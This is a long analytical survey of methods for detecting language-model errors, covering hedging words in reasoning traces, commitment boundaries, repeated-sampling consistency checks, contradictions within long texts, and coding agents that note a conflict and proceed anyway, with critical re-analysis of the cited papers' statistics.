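The most striking result in *SELFDOUBT* is that answers whose traces contained no hedges were right 96.1% of the time (1,330 of 1,384). They made up 25.4% of all answers. This sounds close to a guarantee, but the models were right about 80.5% of the time overall, a figure that follows from the reported improvement of the two-stage rule. The approximate counts are:

| | Hedge in trace | No hedge in trace | Total |
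|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,010 | 54 | 1,064 |
| Right | 3,061 | 1,330 | 4,391 |
| Total | 4,071 | 1,384 | 5,455 |

In *Wrong with Confidence*, three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so the lack of a hedge was little evidence that an answer was right. In these reasoning traces, about 95% of wrong answers had a hedge somewhere in the trace, so the lack of one is useful evidence. A hedge is only a weak warning, because about 70% of right answers had one too, and hedged traces still led to the right answer three times out of four. As a yes/no cue for error, the presence of a hedge has an AUROC of only about 0.63.

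An accuracy of 96% on the safest quarter of answers is also less unusual than it sounds. If a model is right 80.5% of the time and a score has an AUROC of 0.75, with bell-shaped distributions for right and wrong answers, the best-scoring quarter would be about 95% right. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.745, so it might do almost as well if its values were fine-grained enough to pick out a quarter of the answers. The absence of hedges is a convenient test because it needs no cut-off once the word list exists.

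The pooled figure also combines models that differ widely. Claude and Grok produced 60% of the unhedged traces, and about half of each model's summaries had no hedge. Only 4% of Qwen3 4B's traces were unhedged, and 90.3% of those led to right answers. A summary may lack hedges because the provider's summarizer removed them, so the result may reflect the summarizer as much as the model's reasoning.

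Pandey and colleagues argue that unhedged answers are more accurate than the benchmark scores show. One person re-examined the 54 unhedged answers that had been marked wrong and attributed 30 of them to grading problems, such as a wrong answer key or "false" instead of "False". The reviewer found another 16 questions ambiguous and judged the remaining 8 answers to be clear model errors. This gives an adjusted accuracy of 99.4%, or 98.3% if the ambiguous cases count as errors.

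The 96.1% figure is better to use than the audit's 99.4%. The audit could only raise the figure, because it looked only at apparent errors. A wrong answer key can also give a model credit for a wrong answer, and nobody checked the 1,330 answers marked right. The audit also left out the hedged answers, and many of their apparent errors may have come from the same grading problems, so comparing 99.4% with the unadjusted 80.5% is misleading. Finally, the audit attributed an error to the model only after ruling out every other explanation, which tends to settle doubtful cases in the model's favour.

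The full two-stage rule accepted 70.7% of answers, and 89.7% of those were right. For every 100 questions, it accepts about 71 answers, 7 of them wrong, and sets aside the other 29, of which about 17 are right and 12 are wrong. The rule improves on accepting every answer, which would let through 19 or 20 errors, but it still accepts more than a third of those errors.

Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on open-ended questions. Almost all of their questions were multiple choice, and the rest were BIG-Bench Hard tasks with short, fixed answers, such as a number or a sorted list. Answer options might affect hedging, since a model can compare them and eliminate some. They also warn that a prompt or a change in training could remove hedges, or add phrases that sound like checks, without making the answers more reliable. Every unhedged answer would then pass the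 first stage automatically. They nevertheless call the method "production-ready". The abstract of *SELFDOUBT* for the machine learning conference ICML describes it more modestly as a "lightweight trace-level failure diagnostic", which suits the evidence better.

### Hedging after the answer is settled

Scores like HVR treat a hedge in the first sentence of a trace the same as one in the last. This would make sense if models stayed open to changing their answer throughout, but they often settle on one well before the trace ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located this point by cutting traces off after each sentence and forcing the model to answer at once. They recorded the answer and the probability p of its first token, and looked for the sentence that raised this probability the most:

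Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise in probability the commitment boundary. If the probabilities after six sentences are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.94, the boundary is the fourth sentence. In traces by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer abruptly. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the trace for this model, depending on the questions, and after 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model from Google.

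Scalena and colleagues counted sentences with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words, and found broadly similar shares before and after the boundary in all three models they tested. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common of these words on both sides, so a reader can't tell from a "wait" whether the answer is still open.

They also tested whether the text after the boundary affected the answer, by changing some of its numbers. When they changed 20% of those numbers, gpt-oss-20b still gave its original answer in 95% of cases. When they cut off the trace at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the share fell to 61%. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the first left all the earlier reasoning intact for the model to use. But the cut-off experiment also showed that the model usually needed nothing after the boundary to reach the same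 answer.

These results concern when a model settles on an answer, not whether the answer is right. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning greatly increased confidence, and left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. They also caution that the later text may have other uses, such as helping the model estimate its confidence. Still, if much of the hedging comes after the answer is settled, counting it could add noise to a score. Counting only the hedges before that point might work better, but finding the point requires forcing many answers from the model or reading its internal activations, and a user with only the text can do neither.

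The position of hedging and backtracking within a trace seems to matter for predicting errors. Salimi and colleagues divided traces from eight models by relative position and found that expressions of uncertainty were most common near the middle. Around that point, both uncertainty and backtracking were more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer, so backtracking there was more often a sign of trouble than of a successful correction.

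*From Stories to Features* (2026) looked for uncertainty in Qwen3-8B's activations instead of its wording. Traces that led to right and wrong answers began with similar levels of uncertainty. Uncertainty then stayed lower in the traces with right answers, which also shifted sharply towards confidence near the end, while those with wrong answers showed no such shift. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models settle on answers much earlier, because that experiment measured the probability of an answer, which can be high while the activations still reflect the hesitant style of the text.

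### Reading confidence from the whole trace

Counting words ignores most of what a trace contains. Podolak and Verma tested how much more a reader could learn from the alternatives a model considers. They used 270 open-ended questions, some factual and some mathematical, and varied how long DeepSeek-R1-32B had to reason before giving an answer and a confidence percentage. If it tried to stop early, they inserted "Wait" to make it continue.

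Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). With about 220 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.72. On factual questions, the same amount of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed (51% and 53%), so better answers don't fully explain the improvement.

Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini. It listed the possible answers and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. They measured the spread of these probabilities as entropy:

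H = −Σ p(answer) log p(answer)

A trace that leaves two answers equally likely has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while one that leaves them at 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. For the museum question, GPT-4o-mini could take into account that the trace had rejected Oxford, which a count of hedges doesn't capture.

With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the reader's entropy had an AUROC of 0.841, almost as high as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model can't assess its own uncertainty without exploring alternatives in text. The experiment supports the weaker claim that the trace contains enough information for a reader to do about as well as the model. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so the reader wasn't simply recovering DeepSeek's stated confidence, and the scores may reflect partly different information.

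GPT-4o-mini's score may also partly reflect knowledge of the right answers, because it was instructed to add the correct answer to the list of possibilities even if the trace never mentioned it. The traces were unusual as well, because DeepSeek was prompted to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned. Traces written without that instruction might give a reader less evidence to judge by.

### Doubts that don't reach the final answer

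A long answer can contain many claims, and a score for the whole trace doesn't show which are doubtful. Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, had five smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, write biographies, and matched individual claims to the reasoning behind them.

Xu first had a language model remove sentences from each trace that only planned the biography. It then labelled each remaining sentence as speculation, low certainty or high certainty, based on its wording, and matched each fact in the finished biography to the sentences in the trace that supported it. An automatic method checked the facts against Wikipedia.

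The biographies included facts that the trace had stated with high certainty slightly more often than doubtful ones. Many doubtful facts therefore appeared in the text, where the reader may see no sign of the earlier doubt. The labels only partly matched whether facts were true, and only for models with at least 8 billion parameters. These are preliminary results from a short paper without detailed figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

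Removing facts with speculative or uncertain support made the biographies more accurate but also removed some true facts. When the models checked their own claims, they judged them better if they saw only the claim than if they also saw the full trace, which apparently misled them. A small classifier trained to recognize false claims did best when given the claim and only the matching sentences from the trace. This suggests that doubts in a trace are most useful when a program can connect them to a specific claim, although Xu found that features of the claim itself, such as how general it was, also strongly influenced the classifier.

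A model's reasoning trace can also express doubt about whether a question can be answered, even when the final answer doesn't. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, including some that the video gave no way to answer. The researchers checked about 100 confident but unsupported answers from each model for doubt that appeared in the trace but not in the answer. The highest rate was 24%, for a Qwen reasoning model, so a reader of its traces would still have found no such doubt for about three-quarters of these answers.

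## Contradictions between repeated answers

A model may answer a question without hedging, then give a conflicting answer when the user asks it again. At least one of the two answers must be false, but it may be the second one. Mündler and colleagues give an example about the television series *Black Mirror* in which the original sentence was true and the one generated to test it was false.

Agreement between samples proves even less. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time. Five further samples would all repeat it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so a check for any conflict would miss the error more often than not. Twenty samples would all repeat it only 12% of the time, but that would rise to 82% if the model gave the wrong answer 99% of the time.

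Further samples can also contradict a right answer. If a model gives the right answer 90% of the time, at least one of five further samples will conflict with it 41% of the time. Sampling can only show how reliably a model repeats an answer, so it helps to find errors to the extent that models repeat right answers more reliably than wrong ones.

### Provoking a contradiction about each fact

In 2023, Mündler and colleagues published a method that tests one fact at a time. The model first writes an encyclopedia-style description of a person or thing. A small extraction program then splits each fact in a sentence into three parts, such as "he", "was born" and a date. The method removes the third part and asks the model to write the sentence again, using only the preceding text and the first two parts. In this test, ChatGPT gave two birth years, 1955 and 1960, for the computer scientist William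 T. Freeman.

A judge model then reads both sentences, explains whether they conflict, and answers yes or no. If they conflict, a model rewrites the original without the disputed detail, in this case as "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." Freeman was born in 1957, so both of ChatGPT's dates were wrong.

In descriptions of 30 subjects, the method provoked contradictions for 17.7% of sentences from ChatGPT, 15.7% from GPT-4 and 22.9% from Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model. These rates are for 2023 models and don't measure how often a reader would find a contradiction within one answer. They also depend heavily on the wording of the request for a new sentence. Asking ChatGPT simply to continue the text lowered its rate to 5.1%, often because the new sentence was about something else. Asking it to rephrase the original sentence lowered the rate to 0.2%, because a rephrased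 sentence keeps its meaning.

With ChatGPT as the judge, the F1 score for detecting contradictions was about 80% across the four models' texts. This score doesn't measure how well the method found false sentences. Of every 100 pairs that the judge flagged in ChatGPT's text, about 84 were real contradictions. Both sentences would be false in about 53 of those 84 (63.1%), and only one would be false in the other 31. In those 31, the false sentence was probably the original more often than the new one, because the original came from sampling with a good deal of randomness, while ChatGPT wrote the new one with the randomness turned off.

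Mündler and colleagues' rewriting step removed 89.5% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text, apparently without losing information. But they counted a sentence as informative if it didn't lead to a contradiction, so a vague sentence counted as much as a precise one.

On questions from PopQA, the share of ChatGPT's answers that the judge found contradictory fell from 18.2% to 12.7% when the model could use retrieved text. Contradictions often remained when that text was irrelevant or lacked the fact needed.

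### Comparing whole answers

SelfCheckGPT compares the original answer with complete new answers instead of targeting particular facts. One new answer can test many sentences, but it may not mention a given fact, so the method usually needs several new answers. It produces a score but doesn't rewrite the original answer.

Mündler and colleagues adapted their own judge to use 20 samples and found it clearly better than SelfCheckGPT at identifying false sentences. However, they only tested the versions of SelfCheckGPT that use word frequencies, text similarity and automatically generated questions, not those that use NLI or a prompted language model.

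A method that compares an answer with many samples at once may mistake a conflict among the samples for an error in the answer. Cao, Yang and Zhao (2023) avoided this in *AutoHall* by comparing the answer with one sample at a time. They took claims from fact-checking collections and asked models to write a passage of evidence, called a reference, about each claim. They then sampled 13 more references, had the model compare each with the original, and flagged the original if any conflicted with it.

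To avoid labelling references by hand, they had the model decide from the reference whether the claim was true. If its verdict differed from the fact-checkers', they labelled the reference as hallucinated. This test is crude because an invented reference that leads to the right verdict counts as factual.

On two of the three collections, the method labelled 63% to 65% of ChatGPT's references correctly, with F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.71. Half of the references in each test set were hallucinated, so flagging every reference would have given 50% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.67. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at the highest randomness setting, the F1 score was also 0.67 and accuracy was only 52% to 54%, which suggests that the method flagged nearly everything. This is likely because a single conflicting sample is enough to flag a reference. If each of the 13 samples has an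 independent 5% chance of appearing to conflict with a correct reference, the method will flag that reference 49% of the time.

OpenHalDet, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, has newer results for SelfCheckGPT on a wider range of tasks. It covers two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, with five samples per answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the NLI version and for a version that uses BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are.

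| Task | NLI version | BERTScore version |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Summaries | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| School mathematics | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Questions that require theorems | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Program code | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Use of software tools | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Multilingual reading questions | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Neither version was consistently better. The NLI version worked best on school mathematics but was barely better than guessing on questions that require theorems, perhaps because NLI classifiers learn mainly from ordinary sentences. Its results also varied by model, with AUROC on school mathematics ranging from 0.61 for Qwen3-14B to 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B.

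Even the weakest results may be slightly too favourable. The benchmark's main table has about 500 values for 16 methods, and many are close to 0.5 but none is below it. A score that carries no information should fall below 0.5 about half the time, so Li and colleagues may have chosen the direction of some scores after seeing the results.

### How many samples it takes

Sampling takes especially large amounts of compute with reasoning models, because each extra sample is another complete reasoning trace. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the extra samples help. The researchers tested three open-weight models on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple choice, and scored each majority answer by the share of samples that agreed with it. The table gives the average AUROC.

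| Subject | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples | 2 samples and stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Two samples can only agree or disagree, so the formula for a yes/no cue applies. In mathematics, an AUROC of 0.706 means that disagreement was about 41 percentage points more common for wrong answers than for right ones. Going from two samples to five raised AUROC by about 0.06, and from five to eight by only 0.02 to 0.03.

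Averaging agreement with the model's stated confidence helped more than adding samples. The average from two samples beat either measure alone from eight samples in all three groups of subjects. Some of this improvement may come from breaking ties, since agreement between two samples has only two possible values.

Del and colleagues also compared long and short reasoning in one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, with the same total number of tokens. Agreement was much less informative after long reasoning, possibly because the model had already considered and rejected, while reasoning, alternatives that would otherwise have appeared as different answers.

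Commercial models also make more errors when their answers disagree. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Claude 4.5 models on 130 tasks, sampling five answers per task from each model. When all five agreed, the majority answer was wrong 9.5% of the time (40 of 421). When at least one differed, it was wrong 61.6% of the time (61 of 99). These counts give disagreement an AUROC of about 0.76 as a yes/no signal of error.

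This figure is too favourable because 30 of the tasks were instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. For these, Arana and colleagues compared only whether each response followed the instruction, so they measured disagreement using the same checks that marked the responses right or wrong. The measure's AUROC on these tasks was 0.963, but there is no need to compare samples when a program can check whether a response follows the instruction. AUROC was only 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on mathematics word problems.

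### Asking in a different way

Changing the prompt may make a second answer more informative. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, asked GPT-3 a question normally, then asked it again with the answer already begun as "I am not sure but it could be", and used an NLI classifier to compare the two answers. GPT-3 first gave 1839 as the birth date of the plaintiff in an 1892 patent case, then gave 1845 after the hedge, but he was born in 1813.

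They also tried confident openings, such as "It must be". The table gives the share of answers that changed and the AUROC of the automatic method. People judged whether answers changed in a sample of about 1,000 questions from each set, while the AUROC is for the full sets.

| Questions and opening | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, "I am not sure but it could be" | 12% | 55% | 0.727 |
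| HotpotQA, "It must be" | 17% | 67% | 0.746 |
| NQ-open, "I am not sure but it could be" | 10% | 57% | 0.741 |
| NQ-open, "It must be" | 11% | 59% | 0.723 |

SelfCheckGPT-NLI with eight samples had an AUROC of 0.730 on HotpotQA and 0.681 on NQ-open, so one well-chosen extra call did about as well or better. But the hedge itself doesn't seem to be the reason, because the confident opening worked about as well. Joo and colleagues didn't test a neutral opening such as "The answer is", so almost any change to the prompt might work. The test also used text-davinci-003, an old version of GPT-3, and the results may differ for newer models.

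The hedge reduced the probability of the model's answer more when the original answer was wrong than when it was right, while "It must be" had a similar effect in both cases. A user can't see this difference without access to token probabilities.

The classifier also missed some conflicts. When asked what lies 25 miles south of Groom Lake, GPT-3 answered Rachel, Nevada, and then Las Vegas, but the classifier treated the answers as consistent. This mistake happened to help, because the answer key gives Rachel, so detecting the conflict would have caused a false alarm.

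Another way to change the prompt is to ask several questions at once. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters 3,000 factual questions. They asked each question once alone and once in a prompt that combined five related questions. They turned off random sampling, so differences between the answers came from the prompts.

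For nearly every model, both answers received the same mark on 73% to 78% of questions, mostly because both were wrong. Answers with the same mark could still contradict each other. For example, "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" were both marked wrong. On the other 22% to 27% of questions, one answer was right and the other wrong, so the true rate of conflict was at least that high.

Unlike conflicts between two samples from the same prompt, these conflicts also give some indication of which answer to keep. When only one of the two answers was right, it was usually the short one. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth. The later questions may have been about less prominent facts, which could explain some of that drop.

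The methods differ greatly in cost. The table shows what each needs in addition to the original answer.

| Method | New text from the model | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Joo and colleagues | 1 short answer | 1 by an NLI classifier |
| Arana and colleagues | 4 answers | Direct matching of final answers |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI, as tested by Li and colleagues | 5 answers | 5 per sentence by an NLI classifier |
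| Del and colleagues, 8 samples | 7 reasoning traces | Direct matching of final answers |
| Cao and colleagues | 13 references | 13 calls to a language model |
| Mündler and colleagues, typical ChatGPT text | About 15 sentences | About 30 calls to a language model |

The last row is estimated from averages of 9.6 sentences per text and 1.6 facts per sentence, with two calls to judge each pair. Because each call also includes the preceding text, detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the original text. At 2023 prices, that cost about 4 cents per text.

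### Errors that the model repeats

The main weakness of all these methods is that they miss errors when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Arana and colleagues found 101 errors, and in 40 of them all five samples agreed.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this trend continues in newer models, repeated sampling will detect a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

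Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low result was almost inevitable, because semantic entropy measures variation and Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their lack of it. Methods that don't compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more revealing. The AUROC of token probabilities was 0.65 to 0.86 on varying errors and 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors therefore look much like right answers by other measures too.

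How common repeated errors are depends on the definition. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) took three samples per question and counted an error as repeated if at least two gave the same wrong answer. By this looser standard, 59% to 77% of errors by Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were repeated. But the paper counted a question as an error only if all three answers were wrong. This excludes questions the model sometimes got right, where its wrong answers were by definition unstable, so the share of repeated errors is probably too high.

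Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. Darshan and colleagues also tested LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually filling in a masked passage. There were 347 questions that both models got wrong. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17.

Rewording the question may expose some errors that sampling misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone asks an equivalent question from errors that recur however the question is worded.

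*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* points out that if a rewording produces the right answer, the knowledge was already available to the model. But rewording can also change right answers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) found more than 50% inconsistency across prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test. They conclude that existing detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness.

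Asking a different model may help more, because models often don't share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Comparing the two models' answers would expose many of the errors that Qwen repeats, although Llama would also contradict some of Qwen's right answers.

Tan and colleagues also had the second model process the first model's answer, then trained a classifier on the internal activations of both models. On self-consistent errors, AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 with both models' activations, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 with the first model's alone. The classifiers were trained and tested on the same set of questions, and the method requires answers already marked right or wrong and access to the models' internals.

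## Contradictions within a single text or agent run

A contradiction can also appear within a single response. It is harder to interpret when the response includes the model's reasoning, because the model may write something false and then correct it before giving its final answer.

### Repaired and unresolved contradictions

A model might write in a biography that Elena Varga was born in 1931 and died in 1990 at 64. If it then writes, "Correction: she was 59", it has repaired the contradiction. If it writes, "Her age doesn't fit these dates", and moves on to her patents, it has acknowledged the contradiction without resolving it. It may also never mention her age again, which leaves the contradiction unacknowledged. A program that counts contradictions may count all three cases alike, although only the repair leaves the reader with a consistent biography.

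Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, counted contradictions by searching mathematical reasoning for phrases such as "which is impossible", "can't be right" and "but we just showed". They searched 960 traces in which a small Nvidia Nemotron model attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The phrases appeared less than once per 2,000 words, but were somewhat more frequent in wrong traces than in right ones of similar length. Repeated calculation was a clearer sign of error. In the shortest fifth of the traces, the wrong ones recomputed the same numbers about three times as often per word as the right ones. Hedging phrases such as "not sure" appeared about once every 200 words in both.

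Lee and colleagues introduce their count of phrases such as "that can't be right" as a measure of unresolved inconsistencies, but it misses every contradiction that the model's text doesn't flag. It can also include intended contradictions, such as those in a proof by contradiction, which assumes a claim in order to show that it is impossible.

The paper acknowledges in an appendix that its count of contradictions includes both productive ones, which the model diagnoses and resolves, and unproductive ones, after which it gives up or repeats itself. The evidence comes from training the Nemotron model in two ways. Dr. GRPO, an existing method, rewards a trace for its final answer. DASH, the paper's own method, also rewards stretches of reasoning that lead to a right intermediate answer and penalizes those that lead to a wrong one.

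| Problems | Contradiction phrases per trace (Dr. GRPO) | Contradiction phrases per trace (DASH) | Accuracy (Dr. GRPO) | Accuracy (DASH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 62.2% | 65.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 50.3% | 47.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.67 | 0.96 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| Minerva Math | 1.48 | 1.29 | 53.3% | 57.4% |

On AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, the model trained with DASH wrote more contradiction phrases and got more answers right, so a higher count didn't mean worse reasoning. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the extra contradictions were productive. Their table supports this only weakly, because it contains only averages and doesn't show which contradictions ended in a correction. On AIME 2025, the count rose by a third while accuracy fell.

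On one geometry problem, a score based on the number of contradictions would rank the correct trace as riskier than the wrong one. The model trained with ordinary GRPO tried one set of numbers after another until it ran out of space, and Lee and colleagues counted no contradictions in its trace. The model trained with DASH ran into four contradictions, corrected a mistake about how two circles touched, and reached the right answer in about half the length. The wrong trace did contain the word "Impossible", but Lee and colleagues searched only for longer phrases such as "this is impossible".

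Salimi and colleagues' AbductionBench measure avoids part of this problem by counting unresolved contradictions separately from explicit corrections. Traces with wrong answers had more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, before the model had raised its eventual answer as a possibility. Salimi and colleagues call this the earliest signal in a trace that the answer will be wrong.

However, someone following the trace as the model writes it couldn't use the signal that early. The measure marks the step that makes the contradicted claim, but the judge can detect the contradiction only after reading the later step that conflicts with it.

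It is also unclear how strictly the judge applied the definition. Salimi and colleagues illustrate the finding with GPT-5.6-Luna's answer to a mystery about a stolen book. The model names the wrong suspect in its first sentence and interprets everything else to fit. The opening claim is poorly supported, but no later step contradicts it. If the judge often counted claims like this one, the measure would partly reflect weak reasoning in general.

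Corrections may be too rare in some models' traces to be useful as a signal. GPT-5.6-Luna explicitly backtracked in only 1 of 684 traces.

### Reasoning that moves away from its own answer

A trace can also contradict the answer it leads to. Lee and colleagues call it "answer drift" when a trace states the right answer at some point but ends with a wrong one. To find it, they extract every intermediate answer, such as "the answer is 279", and compare each with the answer key.

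In one example from AIME 2025, the untrained Nemotron model calculated the correct answer, 279, then kept checking it with other approaches until it reached its length limit without giving a final answer. In other traces, the first answer is wrong and later checking fixes it. A reader without the answer key can see that the answer changed, but not whether the change corrected a mistake or introduced one. Answer drift is therefore useful for training, where the correct answers are known, but users can't rely on it directly to spot errors.

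Tests that grade only final answers can't detect the opposite mismatch, where a right answer doesn't follow from the reasoning before it. Salimi and colleagues recommend that future evaluations report separately whether answers agree with their reasoning traces.

### Coding agents that act against their own reasoning

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files. It can acknowledge a conflict in its reasoning and then act as if the conflict didn't exist. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) tested whether this behaviour predicts that a coding agent will fail.

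Their definition requires an agent to explicitly state a conflict, for instance between a command's output and the agent's plan, and then take its next action as if the conflict were settled, without resolving it. Gathering evidence, arguing for one side or revising the plan to fit both all count as resolving it. An agent that writes "I'm not sure this library can do it, but it's the best option I have" doesn't meet the definition, because it has given a reason for going ahead.

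In one task, an agent had to work out which variables in a dataset influence which others, given that nothing influences the variable U. Its algorithm returned two arrows pointing into U. The agent wrote that this "contradicts the constraint that U has no parents", then reversed both arrows without considering whether they were a sign of a deeper problem, such as a hidden common cause. The run failed. The example is disputable because some readers would call reversing the arrows a revision of the plan.

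Pandya and colleagues collected 44 runs by an agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on command-line tasks, of which 28 failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each complete run and flagged any passage that fitted the definition. For comparison, they counted words such as "however", "but", "wait" and "contradicts" in the agent's reasoning, and treated runs above the median count as risky. They repeated the test on 43 runs with Gemma4-31B. The AUROC values below are calculated from the counts with the formula for a yes/no cue.

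| Runs and method | Failures among flagged runs | Failures among other runs | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, judge | 15 of 16 (94%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 47 points | 0.74 |
| Qwen, word count | 19 of 21 (90%) | 9 of 23 (39%) | 51 points | 0.78 |
| Gemma, judge | 9 of 12 (75%) | 17 of 31 (55%) | 20 points | 0.58 |
| Gemma, word count | 15 of 21 (71%) | 11 of 22 (50%) | 21 points | 0.61 |

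The judge's result on Qwen is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Three of the flagged runs were also examples in the judge's instructions, but leaving them out reduced the gap by only a point. The judge missed 13 of the 28 failures, and counting words did slightly better than the judge.

Pandya and colleagues argue that the comparison is unfair to the judge because the judge flagged fewer runs. When they took only the 16 runs with the most marker words, 14 had failed, compared with 15 of the 16 runs the judge flagged. A difference of one run is too small to show that either method is better.

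All ten runs that both methods flagged had failed, and Pandya and colleagues present this as a possible basis for a more precise combined test. But 15 of the 16 runs that the judge flagged had also failed. Ten runs picked at random from those 16 would all be failures 38% of the time, so the perfect record is weak evidence that the combined test is more precise than the judge alone.

Some of the gap on Qwen also seems to reflect how much the agent wrote. Pandya and colleagues divided the runs into three groups by the length of their reasoning. Flagged runs failed more often by 40 points in the middle and top groups, but less often by 31 points in the group with the least reasoning. The overall gap of 47 points can't be a weighted average of these figures, as they describe it, because it is larger than all of them. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the groups, presumably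 because agents that wrote more were flagged more often and were more likely to fail.

The gap on Gemma was not significant (p = 0.31). Pandya and colleagues attribute much of the weaker result to 13 runs that contained no written reasoning, which the judge could never flag. But by their own counts, these runs seem to explain little of it. Eight of the 13 failed, so excluding them leaves 9 failures among 18 unflagged runs and widens the gap only from 20 points to 25. The judge may also have been a poor fit for Gemma's style, because the definition and examples in its instructions came from Qwen runs.

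Among flagged runs that failed, the first flagged passage came late, after a median of 84% of the run for Qwen and 83% for Gemma, with a median of nine and five steps left, respectively. That could be early enough to stop an agent before its last actions, but not to save much of the work. The judge also read the whole run. If the ending showed that the agent had failed, the judge may have been more likely to find fault with earlier passages. A monitor that reads during the run might raise fewer flags or different ones.

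No person checked whether the flagged passages fit the definition, and Pandya and colleagues consider this the most important limitation. When Claude rewrote eight flagged runs to remove or soften words like "contradicts", the judge still flagged all eight. This is some evidence that the judge responds to more than particular words, although using the same model to rewrite and to judge may have made the result more likely. The judge also seems to have made mistakes. Three of the 12 flagged Gemma runs succeeded, and the researchers say that in all three the agent had hedged or double-checked and then resolved the conflict. The flags may therefore predict failure for some other reason, such as agents expressing more doubt on hard tasks.

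### How often contradictions appear in long texts

Long stories are convenient for counting contradictions because the facts are set within the story, so a checker needs no outside source. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 2,000 prompts asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini then extracted passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each error. The table shows some results for models released in 2024 and 2025.

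| Model | Average length (words) | Errors found per story | Errors found per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, even though the number of sentence pairs that could conflict grows much faster.

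The 19 error types counted in the totals include some that aren't self-contradictions, such as abandoned plot threads and shifts in tone. In one example, a character in 19th-century London takes out an iPhone, which conflicts with history rather than with another sentence. But the most common errors concerned factual details and the order of events, where one passage typically conflicts with another.

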